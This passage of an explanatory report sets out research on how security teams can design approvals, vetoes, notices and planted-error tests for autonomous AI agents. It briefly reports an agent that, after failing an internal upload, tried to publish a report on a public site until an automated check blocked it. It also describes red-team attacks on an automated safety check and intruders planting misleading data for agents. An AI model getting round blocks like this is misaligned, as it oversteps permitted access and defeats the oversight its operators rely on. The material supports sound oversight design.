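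Most research can't show whether the effect of transparency depends on how autonomous a system is. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which more transparency made people much more accurate and somewhat faster at working with automation, and also made them depend on it more. These results are averages over many kinds of automation. To find out whether autonomy changes the effect, researchers have to vary both transparency and autonomy.

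### Varying autonomy and transparency separately

The simplest experiment of this kind combines two levels of autonomy with two displays. Suppose a security team tries all four combinations on its analysts. The system either asks for approval to isolate a machine or isolates it and then informs the analyst. The message either states the action alone or adds reasons and records. The scores below are invented. Trust runs from 1 to 7, and "caught" is the share of mistaken isolations that analysts reject or reverse.

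| Invented scores | Bare notice | Reasons and records | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Trust 4.6, 50% caught | Trust 4.8, 60% caught | +0.2, +10 points |
| Execute and inform | Trust 3.4, 20% caught | Trust 5.0, 25% caught | +1.6, +5 points |

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two changes:

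$$\text{trust: } 1.6 - 0.2 = +1.4 \qquad\qquad \text{errors caught: } 5 - 10 = -5 \text{ points}$$

In this example, reasons and records raise trust most when the system acts by itself, but that is also when they help least with catching mistakes. A team that measured only trust would conclude that the fuller notice worked very well at the higher level of autonomy.

Testing fewer combinations can mislead too. With the bare notice, more autonomy cut analysts' trust by 1.2 points. But if the team compared only approval with a bare notice and "execute and inform" with a full one, trust would rise from 4.6 to 5.0, and someone might wrongly conclude that analysts like autonomy.

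When each person sees only one combination of transparency and autonomy, detecting an interaction between the two takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

### An assistant that recommends or acts

The experiment closest to this design was about online shopping. In *When Interfaces "Act for You"* (2026), 72 adults filled a cart with the help of a chat assistant while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In some tasks, the assistant only recommended products, coupons and shipping options. In others, it made the changes itself, and participants could undo them. About half the participants saw short statements of what the assistant was doing or suggesting. The rest also saw a preview of the actions and a reason for them.

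The table shows how much the preview and reason changed people's ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Trust | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant recommended | +0.55 | +0.09 |
| When the assistant acted | +1.51 | +0.81 |
| Interaction | +0.96 | +0.72 |

With short statements, people trusted the assistant 0.35 points less when it acted than when it recommended. With previews and reasons, they trusted it about 0.6 points more when it acted. So the effect of transparency on trust depended strongly on autonomy in this experiment.

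People's corrections followed a different pattern. The odds that they would override the assistant were about three times as high when it acted as when it only made a recommendation, and the preview made no detectable difference to this. Part of the increase may come from how overrides were measured, since a shopper can ignore an unwanted recommendation but has to undo an unwanted action.

The eye-tracking results are ambiguous. When the assistant acted, people who had the preview looked at the updated cart or its controls a third of a second sooner. But they also spent more time looking at the chat and switched their gaze between the chat and the controls about 30% less often. The paper interprets this as more efficient checking, but people may also have checked less. The experiment included no deliberate mistakes by the assistant, so it can't show whether people with previews would have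 caught more or fewer.

The exact figures may also be unreliable. The paper reports an average rating of 5.18 on a scale that ends at 5, so either the rating or the description of the scale is wrong.

### Results from control rooms and vehicles

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that transparency helped people in nuclear control rooms work with automation that controlled individual components. The benefits did not reappear when the automation carried out the steps of procedures itself. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to "agent-oriented automation", the kind most like an AI agent that contains attacks.

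The shopping and nuclear results are compatible because the shopping result concerns trust and the nuclear result concerns performance. If both held in a SOC, a fuller display would make analysts trust an autonomous agent more without helping them supervise it, which would risk overtrust. This is still a concern rather than a finding, and Skraaning and Jamieson compared separate experiments, so the difference might come from something other than autonomy.

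Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (2020), studied a system that asks permission. They recruited 360 students, 120 each from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, to steer five simulated drones away from each other and from hazards. They divided the students among four conditions:

- The map highlighted predicted conflicts, and students rerouted the drones by hand.
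- The system asked permission to reroute a drone but did not show the conflict that had prompted the request.
- The system asked permission and also highlighted the conflict.
- Students had no help.

Trust was lowest when the system did not show the reason for its requests. American and Turkish students accepted an average of about 5 such requests, compared with 13 when they could also see the conflict. Taiwanese students accepted 11 and 15. In this task, accepting was usually the right choice, because the proposed routes were always safe and only 10% of the conflict warnings were false. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether visible reasons help people refuse bad requests. Students without any aid were the best at keeping drones out of hazard areas, which the paper calls counterintuitive.

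When students could not see the reason, those who trusted the system more also accepted more of its requests (r = 0.30). When they could see it, trust and acceptance were almost unrelated (r = 0.09). This may be because people who can't see the conflict have only their general opinion of the system to rely on, while people who can see it judge the request on its merits, which is what a SOC should want. But the evidence for this difference is thin. Each student's two sessions aren't separate evidence, and even if they are counted that way, the two correlations are barely distinguishable.

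This design can't test for an interaction effect on trust, because the students without help had no automation to trust. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in part of their experiment. They had 142 students choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. Depending on their group, the students saw no extra information, the system's scores for each vehicle, or the scores and how the system calculated them. For half the missions, the system also recommended a vehicle, and 17.5% of its recommendations were wrong.

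Showing the calculation as well as the scores raised trust from 2.14 to 2.57 on a five-point scale. The increase was about the same with a recommendation (*d* = 0.58) as without one (*d* = 0.53). (The effect size *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Students who saw the calculation also made correct decisions about four seconds faster than those who saw only the scores, so more information doesn't have to slow people down if the design makes it quick to use.

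Extra information made students' choices more accurate when they had a recommendation (*d* = 0.50) but not detectably so when they didn't. Gegoff and colleagues tested the interaction directly and found that the difference between the two effects could easily have been due to chance, so the results don't establish that transparency improves accuracy only alongside a recommendation.

This experiment covers only the low end of the autonomy scale. The system never acted or asked to act, so both conditions amount to decision support. The shopping experiment included both advising and acting, which may be why it found an interaction for trust and this one did not.

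### When users choose

Some studies set either transparency or autonomy and let people choose the other. Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, showed 206 licensed drivers pictures of a trip in a self-driving car. Half saw only a map and the car's speed, while the other half also saw the data the car was processing and what it planned to do. After each of six scenes, the drivers rated their trust and chose what to do, from taking the wheel to checking their phones. The researchers converted each choice into a level of autonomy from 0 to 3.

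Showing drivers more information slightly raised their average trust on a busy highway but had no detectable effect on it in a quiet suburb. The effect size on the highway was 0.17, on a scale from 0, when two groups' ratings don't differ, to 1, when everyone in one group gives a higher rating than everyone in the other. More information affected how much autonomy drivers granted the car in only one scene (0.21), when the car slowed down for no visible reason and the fuller display could explain why. Whether the car was on the highway or in the suburb had a much larger effect on autonomy (0.36 to 0.64).

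Drivers' trust also varied less between the two settings than the autonomy they granted. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a separate paper on the same participants, quotes one driver who wrote, "I feel safe, but i prefer to take over". Better explanations probably won't persuade a security team to let an agent isolate payment servers, and the team would be right to resist, since the risk of a wrongful isolation stays the same.

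The drivers chose the level of autonomy themselves, so this study can't show how transparency affects trust at a given level. It also relied on what people said they would do in an imagined car.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) let users themselves decide how much of a system's reasoning to see. The system always recommended one of two vehicles and was right 80% of the time. In two experiments with 73 and 88 students, people chose the fuller display on only about 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission looked hard, but not when a mistake would cost them more money. A fifth never chose it. Decisions were no more accurate when people had the choice than when the display was fixed.

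The same paper pools six experiments from this research group. The fuller display raised trust and made people better overall at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but the improvement came from accepting more right recommendations. People did not get detectably better at rejecting wrong ones, and they became more inclined to agree with the system. For alert triage, this improvement is less useful than better rejection of wrong recommendations would be, because the serious mistake is accepting a wrong "harmless" verdict.

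### The user's own sense of autonomy

"Autonomy" can also mean a person's feeling of being free to make their own decisions. In *The Transparency Paradox*, 557 business students made organizational decisions with AI recommendations that came with either detailed or minimal reasons. Those who got detailed reasons felt slightly less autonomous (an average of 3.73 against 3.84, *d* = −0.19). The AI's own autonomy did not change, since it only made recommendations.

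The effect is tiny. If one student were picked at random from each group, the one given detailed reasons would report less autonomy about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also reports that the effect was about twice as large for men, reversed in people who were very open to new experiences, and disappeared by the ages of 23 to 25. Because the overall effect is so small, some of these patterns may be due to chance. If the age pattern is real, most working analysts are too old to be affected.

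The shopping experiment included a similar measure of how much control people felt they had. Reasons and previews made almost no difference to this feeling when the assistant made recommendations, but increased it when the assistant acted. Worry that explanations will make analysts feel bossed around is therefore a poor reason to remove them, especially from a system that acts.

### What to show at each level

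As autonomy rises, the user's decision changes. With decision support, the analyst decides whether the laptop is infected. Under approval or veto, they decide whether isolating it now is wise. Once the system has acted, they decide whether to undo the action, and under full automation, somebody must decide whether the system keeps its permission to act. The table separates information supported by experiments from information that seems sensible but wasn't tested at that level in any of these experiments.

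| Level | Experimental support | Design judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | The factors behind the recommendation and how the system combined them | The strongest fact against the verdict; the kinds of alert on which the system often fails |
| Human approval | The event that prompted the request | The exact action and machine; the likely consequences; the strongest fact against acting |
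| Human veto | None | Everything listed for approval; the time left; what happens if nobody answers |
| Execute and inform | What the system is doing and why (for trust and the feeling of control only) | Whether the action succeeded; how to undo it, and until when; what the system could not check |
| Full automation | None | A searchable record of every action; regular summaries of actions and known mistakes; a warning when conditions change |

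The evidence for decision support comes mostly from the vehicle experiments. It doesn't extend to confidence figures. A related study, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that information about the automation's confidence did not improve accuracy. The evidence for approval comes from the drone experiment, and the evidence for "execute and inform" comes from the shopping assistant study. None of this evidence shows that the display helps people catch a system's wrongful actions.

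It is also hard to tell which item in a display is responsible for its effect. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, notes that all the studies it covered compared displays ranging from less to more transparent. If a display with both reasons and predictions works better than one with neither, the improvement might come from the reasons alone.

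The amount of detail should not simply grow with autonomy. An analyst can read a full account of 16 isolations a day, but not of 892 closed alerts. Under full automation, the reader is more likely to be a manager or investigator who wants to know what happened last month. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, make a similar point about nuclear plants: after automation fails, license holders and regulators must be able to trace what it did. The system's record should therefore cover the alerts it closed as well as the machines it isolated.

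The more a system does on its own, the more it matters that users are reluctant to ask for detail. If a fifth of analysts never open the fuller display, the notice itself has to include everything they need to decide whether to veto an action. For the accountant's laptop, it might read "This laptop will be isolated in two minutes unless you stop it. After a remote login from a new address, all stored passwords were read. Payroll is running on this machine."

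### How far driving and control-room results apply to security

The tasks are similar to security work in that people supervise a system that is usually right, with little time and some responsibility for the result. Analysts who couldn't see the reason for a request would probably be no happier about it than the students steering drones were.

The results on catching errors are harder to apply to a SOC. Students in the vehicle experiments could check a recommendation on one screen, and the system was wrong about once every five or six times. They also learned after every mission whether the system had been right. An analyst may have to search several databases to check a "harmless" verdict, might find one mistake in hundreds of verdicts, and may never hear about an attack they missed. All three differences make overtrust more likely in a SOC, so a display that didn't help students reject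 wrong advice in the laboratory is unlikely to help analysts do so.

Drivers can also check what the car shows them about the road by looking through the windshield, and they can get hurt if it is wrong, while much of what an analyst sees of an attack comes through software, sometimes the same software that produced the verdict.

The shopping experiment has the cleaner design, but Skraaning and Jamieson's warning about automation that carries out procedures is more relevant to security because experienced analysts are more like nuclear operators than online shoppers. Unlike nuclear operators, though, analysts face intruders who can plant cover stories in the data an agent reads, as in Canale's simulated attacks. If those stories reach the agent's preview, a display that increases analysts' trust in the agent helps the intruder.

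## Designing approvals, vetoes and notices

After a team has chosen how much autonomy to allow for an action, it still has to design how a person can approve, stop or reverse that action. Suppose that at 2:19 a.m. the system chooses to isolate the accountant's laptop. The table uses invented details to show what the analyst's screen could say under human approval, human veto, and "execute and inform", where the notice comes after the action.

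| | Approval | Veto | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate from the network? | Isolation starts in two minutes | Isolated at 2:19 |
| Target | Accountant's laptop, now running payroll | Same | Same |
| Evidence | 2:11 remote login from a new address; 2:14 all stored passwords read | Same | Same, plus the network's confirmation that the laptop is offline |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, in five minutes, but payroll must restart | Same | Same, with a "Reconnect" button |
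| If nobody answers | The laptop stays online, and the request goes to the on-call manager at 2:24 | The system isolates the laptop | The laptop stays offline, and the shift leader must review the case by 3:00 |

The last row is easy to forget. The team should choose the default by comparing the harm from waiting with the harm from a wrongful isolation, as in the earlier rule.

### How each design fails

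An approval step fails if the agent's action differs from the one shown to the person approving it. For example, an agent might describe its request as "isolate the accountant's laptop" when the command covers every laptop in the finance department. The software should therefore generate the on-screen description from the command itself, not from the agent's description, and the approval should cover only that command. The approval should also expire, because a request that made sense when it was sent may be wrong a few hours later.

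Refusing a request can also have unexpected results, because agents look for other ways to finish a task. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company where its agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A refusal screen could let the analyst choose between "try another way" and "stop and wait for me".

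A veto fails when the countdown ends before anyone can check the case. Suppose six two-minute countdowns to isolate machines start together, and an analyst needs a minute to check each case. The analyst can check two, and the system isolates the other four machines without review. An intruder could set off such a burst on purpose. The team can limit how many countdowns run at once, but the machines in the queue then stay online longer.

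A notice fails when nobody reads it or when the damage is already permanent. When hundreds of messages go to a shared channel, no specific person is responsible for reading them, so each notice needs a named reader and a deadline for reviewing it.

### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

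Suppose an agent sends an analyst 200 requests a day, and one in 2,000 is harmful. The analyst would see a harmful request about once every ten working days, or about 22 times in a year of 220 working days, though more than a third of ten-day stretches would contain none. Reviewing each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes a day. An analyst who approved everything unread would be right 99.95% of the time, and would do no worse than a careful colleague on the nine days out of ten when no harmful request arrived.

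People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. Wolfe's group later found that rarity mainly made people readier to answer "nothing there" and had much less effect on their ability to tell whether a target was present. Reading a request is a different task from searching a picture, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over, but harmful requests in the example are twenty times rarer than the rarest tools in the study.

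Some of these misses are slips of habit. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe's group then showed that people still missed many rare targets in harder pictures. A "cancel" button that works for ten seconds after each approval would be easy to add, but it would help only an analyst who notices the mistake.

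The best figures on approving an agent's requests come from Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running most commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because if one request in 2,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.95%.

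Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. A research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 89% of the same commands.

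The result serves Anthropic's interests. Developers at work might be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to protect. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Fatigue could explain the decline over a session, but the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% in this test, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked.

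If the analyst in the example caught 13.6% of harmful requests, they would stop three of the 22 in a year. They would spend about 370 hours on reviews, or more than 120 hours for each harmful action stopped.

People who tire of approval requests also turn them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands skip approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A security team should therefore decide centrally which requests to drop, so that tired analysts don't each make that decision themselves.

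### Which actions people want to approve

If an AI system asks for approval less often, its designers must choose which actions still need a person's approval. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied what users would choose. Twenty computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They had it find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

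In the email task, the agent sent the message without showing it to the student first. Students' wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the others, and their trust averaged 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One had told the agent to send the message but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions".

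Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without permission. They suggest that people want to confirm actions that are irreversible and visible to outsiders. High stakes alone did not produce the reaction, since students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task.

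The study can't show which feature of the email mattered. Sending it was the only task that was at once irreversible, visible to outsiders and social. In the assignment check, by contrast, the agent only gave advice, and the student would have submitted the file. Students also rated the agent's success lowest on the email (3.70), so disappointment with the message may explain some of the lost trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected the result. An agent that showed drafts might not have caused this reaction.

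If a security team followed the students' preferences, its AI system would ask for confirmation before wiping a server or telling customers about a breach, which seems right. It would not ask before closing an alert, because nobody outside the team sees that happen and anyone can reopen the alert. But a wrongly closed alert can hide an intruder, as in Canale's simulation. Users' preferences about approvals are therefore useful for predicting what will upset them, but they don't cover everything that needs checking.

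Small side effects also matter to users. Eight of the 20 students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without mentioning it. Pochampally and colleagues propose a running log of the files an agent touches, though they warn that people will ignore a log that is too detailed. In security work, the notice about the laptop should also mention any accounts the agent locked or settings it changed.

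### Approving a plan before the agent starts

A team can also ask for one approval of the whole plan instead of approval at every step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both approaches with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some people could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct, overall and for three of the tasks.

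| | Neither | Checked steps | Edited plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange: the plan was flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip: the plan was right, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarm: the plan was right | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

Involving people helped when there was a mistake to fix at that stage. The plan for exchanging currency combined two transactions in one step, and the agent skipped one unless someone split the step. For the trip, people could catch the wrong itinerary only as the agent chose it. But when the alarm plan was already right, people who could edit it made it worse. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement reliably improved the results.

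People also couldn't tell good plans from bad ones. On average across the tasks, people who saw the plan but couldn't edit it said they trusted 87% of the correct plans and 87% of the flawed ones. Some flawed plans still led to the right result, so trusting them was not always a mistake. But the currency plan never worked as written, and more than 80% of this group trusted it. Being able to edit plans or check steps did not make people's trust more accurate, and it made the work more demanding.

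The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the success rates are out of date. Flaws in plausible plans may still be hard to spot, though. Better models presumably make fewer planning mistakes, but the remaining ones could be subtler, and people could miss them more easily because they are rarer.

More encouragingly, Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single requests. People clearly engage more with plans, but this doesn't show that they reject the right ones, because a developer may turn down a sound plan to get a different design. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans did so, and the plans got slightly worse on average.

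A containment plan for the laptop might be to isolate it, reset the accountant's passwords and then search other machines for the same intruder. Approving the whole plan at once would save the analyst two interruptions and let them object to the order of the steps, which they wouldn't see if each step came as a separate request. The approval shouldn't cover actions prompted by what the search finds, such as isolating a payment server, because the analyst didn't know about those when approving the plan.

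### Comparing the remedies

Sending people fewer but riskier requests has the most support. Suppose a filter lets 180 of the 200 daily requests through without review and sends the analyst the other 20, including nine in ten of the harmful ones. About one in 220 of the requests the analyst sees is now harmful, instead of one in 2,000, and the same 100 minutes allow five minutes for each request instead of 30 seconds. The filter misses two harmful requests a year, but the team still stops more than before if the analyst catches over 15% of the harmful requests they see, up from 13.6%. The extra time per request should be enough for that.

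Anthropic's records from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in the kind of work they were doing may explain part of the gap.

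The main drawback of this remedy is that the filter makes mistakes, and attackers will look for them. When the safety company Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automated check with invented cases, the check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. A fixed list of actions that always go to a person limits the damage. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

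Little evidence shows that previews help people catch mistakes, although they are popular. In the shopping experiment described earlier, previews and reasons raised trust without detectably changing how often people overrode the assistant. A preview should help most when the reviewer can judge the content directly, as with an email to customers. Previews slow the agent down, and the agent can't accurately preview a step that depends on the result of an earlier one.

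Batching means collecting requests and presenting them together. None of the studies above tested it on its own, so its value is a matter of judgment. If 20 requests to isolate machines appear in one list, the analyst can more easily notice a payment server among the laptops, but can also approve all 20 with one click. An hourly batch can delay a response by up to an hour, giving an intruder more time to act, so batching suits routine work, such as installing software updates, much better than containment.

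Asking for the analyst's own judgment first is a form of cognitive forcing. The screen could show the evidence about the laptop and let the analyst choose to isolate it, leave it online or investigate before revealing the agent's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations. People liked the most effective versions least, and those who enjoy demanding thinking benefited most. Spillner and colleagues, as noted earlier, found no evidence that deciding first reduced overreliance, so the benefit is uncertain. An extra 30 seconds on each of 200 daily requests would also add 100 minutes of work a day, so this step is suitable only for the few requests that remain after filtering.

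A second reviewer would raise the share of harmful requests caught from 13.6% to 25% if the two people's mistakes were unrelated, but their mistakes are probably related. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task, and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events the automation failed to report and to follow its wrong advice. Two people who read the same misleading screen can easily make the same mistake, and each may also rely on the other to check.

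In Anthropic's figures, the testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% the check stopped alone. A second reviewer is therefore worth adding mainly for permanent actions, and only if that person works from different evidence and doesn't see the first reviewer's answer. For the laptop, one person could examine its records while the other phones the accountant.

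### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on transparency and human oversight, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and most security operations tools probably do not fall into that class.

The transparency rule, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires providers to supply instructions that deployers (the organizations using a system) can understand. The instructions must state:

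- the system's purpose and its tested level of accuracy
- known circumstances that could affect its accuracy or create risks
- how to interpret its output, where applicable
- the measures for human oversight
- how to collect and read its logs, where relevant

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires a system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act doesn't generally require approval before each action, so a veto or notice could comply if it gave people enough control.

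Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since in Vicente and Matute's third experiment a general warning made no measurable difference while people were using the AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even if the provider writes a clear warning, the customer controls part of that context, such as whether an analyst gets 20 or 200 requests a day.

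Remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work where they consider the rule disproportionate.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems on the market by the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

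Whether a security tool is high-risk depends on what it protects and how. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from electricity grids. The high-risk ones include cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter, and software that detects anomalies to support decisions about shutdowns. Software that only monitors the grid's networks for cyberattacks and alerts staff is not high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that a tool outside the infrastructure category could still be high-risk on other grounds.

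It is harder to tell whether the cybersecurity exemption covers agents that take action. The monitoring tool in the Commission's example runs separately from the systems that control the grid. An agent with permission to disconnect a control computer at a power station could endanger people if it made a mistake, and the amended Act counts components whose failure endangers health and safety as safety components. An operator planning to use such an agent should get legal advice before assuming that the exemption covers it.

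The Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a company, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. An air defense system like Patriot would therefore be exempt. Because of the word "exclusively", a product sold to both an army and a bank is not exempt when the bank uses it. The exemption is less clear for police and intelligence work, and national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law.

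Companies that use ordinary security tools already have one duty under the amended Act. It requires providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not, to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, though it sets no required level. Buyers can also ask for the information listed in Article 13 to be included in the contract, especially the circumstances in which the system's accuracy is known to fall.

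## Testing for overtrust with planted errors

If only one "harmless" verdict in 892 is wrong, analysts rarely get a chance to show whether they would notice a mistake. Testers can create more chances by inserting wrong outputs on purpose, called planting errors, and counting how many people catch them. The method is older than today's AI. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point to software testers who plant faults in code and nuclear plant operators who must practice on simulated emergencies.

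### Setting up a test before deployment

The best test cases are the team's own old alerts, if someone has independently established whether each was a real attack. Testers plant a false negative by labeling a real attack "harmless", and a false positive by labeling a harmless event an attack. As a false negative, the alert about the accountant's laptop would keep its original records, including the 2:11 remote login, and come with the sort of explanation the system normally gives, such as that the nightly backup caused the activity. The records must contain enough evidence to expose the mistake, or even a careful analyst can only guess.

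If the team has collected real mistakes made by the system, it should use those too, because they may be harder to spot than invented ones. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who check the matches that face recognition software proposes. The share of false matches that reviewers caught was less than half as large at the software's strictest setting as at looser settings. Similarly, the mistakes that a better system still makes may be the ones analysts are least able to catch.

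Some analysts need to judge the same cases without the AI, to show how well people do unaided. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers rated 80% and 20% correctly. These figures don't show how the readers would have rated the same 12 mammograms without a suggestion. The run of correct suggestions at the start is worth copying, because analysts at work will have seen many correct verdicts before they meet a wrong one.

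The test needs planted errors of both kinds and plenty of correct verdicts. As Gan and Gan note, someone who rejects everything would otherwise seem to detect errors perfectly.

Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what would count as failure. For example, it might decide not to deploy the system if analysts who use it miss over 10 percentage points more of the planted attacks than analysts who don't. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), similarly asks organizations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in a test plan. Without a fixed threshold, a team that has already paid for a system will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

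### The Microsoft trial

The most useful example in security is *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested an agent the company sells for sorting emails that employees report as possible phishing. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, and about a quarter had less than a year's experience.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts judged 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. For example, for a malicious email that impersonated Microsoft 365, Bono changed the verdict to "harmless" and attached the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono planted ten false negatives and five false positives this way.

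Each analyst judged 25 emails. The agent had classified 23 of them correctly, four as malicious and 19 as harmless. The other two were planted errors, one malicious email labeled harmless (a false negative) and one harmless email labeled malicious (a false positive). The agent's "malicious" verdicts were therefore right four times out of five, and its "harmless" verdicts 19 times out of 20.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | What the screen showed about the agent |
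|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Unaware | 59 | The five "malicious" verdicts first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | The five "malicious" verdicts first | Its verdict, its explanation and how often each verdict is right |

The next table compares the aware group with the control group, who judged the same kinds of email without help.

| Type of email | Aware | Control | Difference |
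|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right: analyst says malicious | 88% | 82% | +6 points |
| Harmless, agent right: analyst says harmless | 86% | 65% | +21 points |
| Planted false negative: analyst misses the attack | 46% | 17% | +29 points |
| Planted false positive: analyst says malicious | 54% | 48% | +6 points |

The two 6-point differences could easily be due to chance, but the other two are too large for chance to be a likely explanation. A "harmless" verdict made analysts much more willing to call an email harmless, whether or not it was. Their ability to tell attacks from harmless emails changed much less (*d′* of 1.18 with the verdicts and 1.34 without).

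Whether this was overtrust depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Across the 20 emails that the agent called harmless, analysts who saw its verdicts each raised about four fewer false alarms and missed about 0.3 more attacks. That is a net benefit unless a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In security it often is, but the trial's pay scheme gave four points for a correct answer on a malicious email and one for a harmless email, and also rewarded speed. Accepting all 20 "harmless" verdicts without reading the emails would have earned 19 points, slightly more than the 18.5 or so that the aware group averaged. The analysts may have been responding sensibly to the incentives, so a team that copies this design should set the points to reflect the harm that each kind of error would do in its own work.

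Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, based on the similar results on planted false positives. They also spent longer on malicious emails than the control group did, which supports this conclusion. But each analyst saw only one planted false positive, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −13 to +25 points, so the trial can't rule out substantial rubber-stamping.

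### What the unaware group adds

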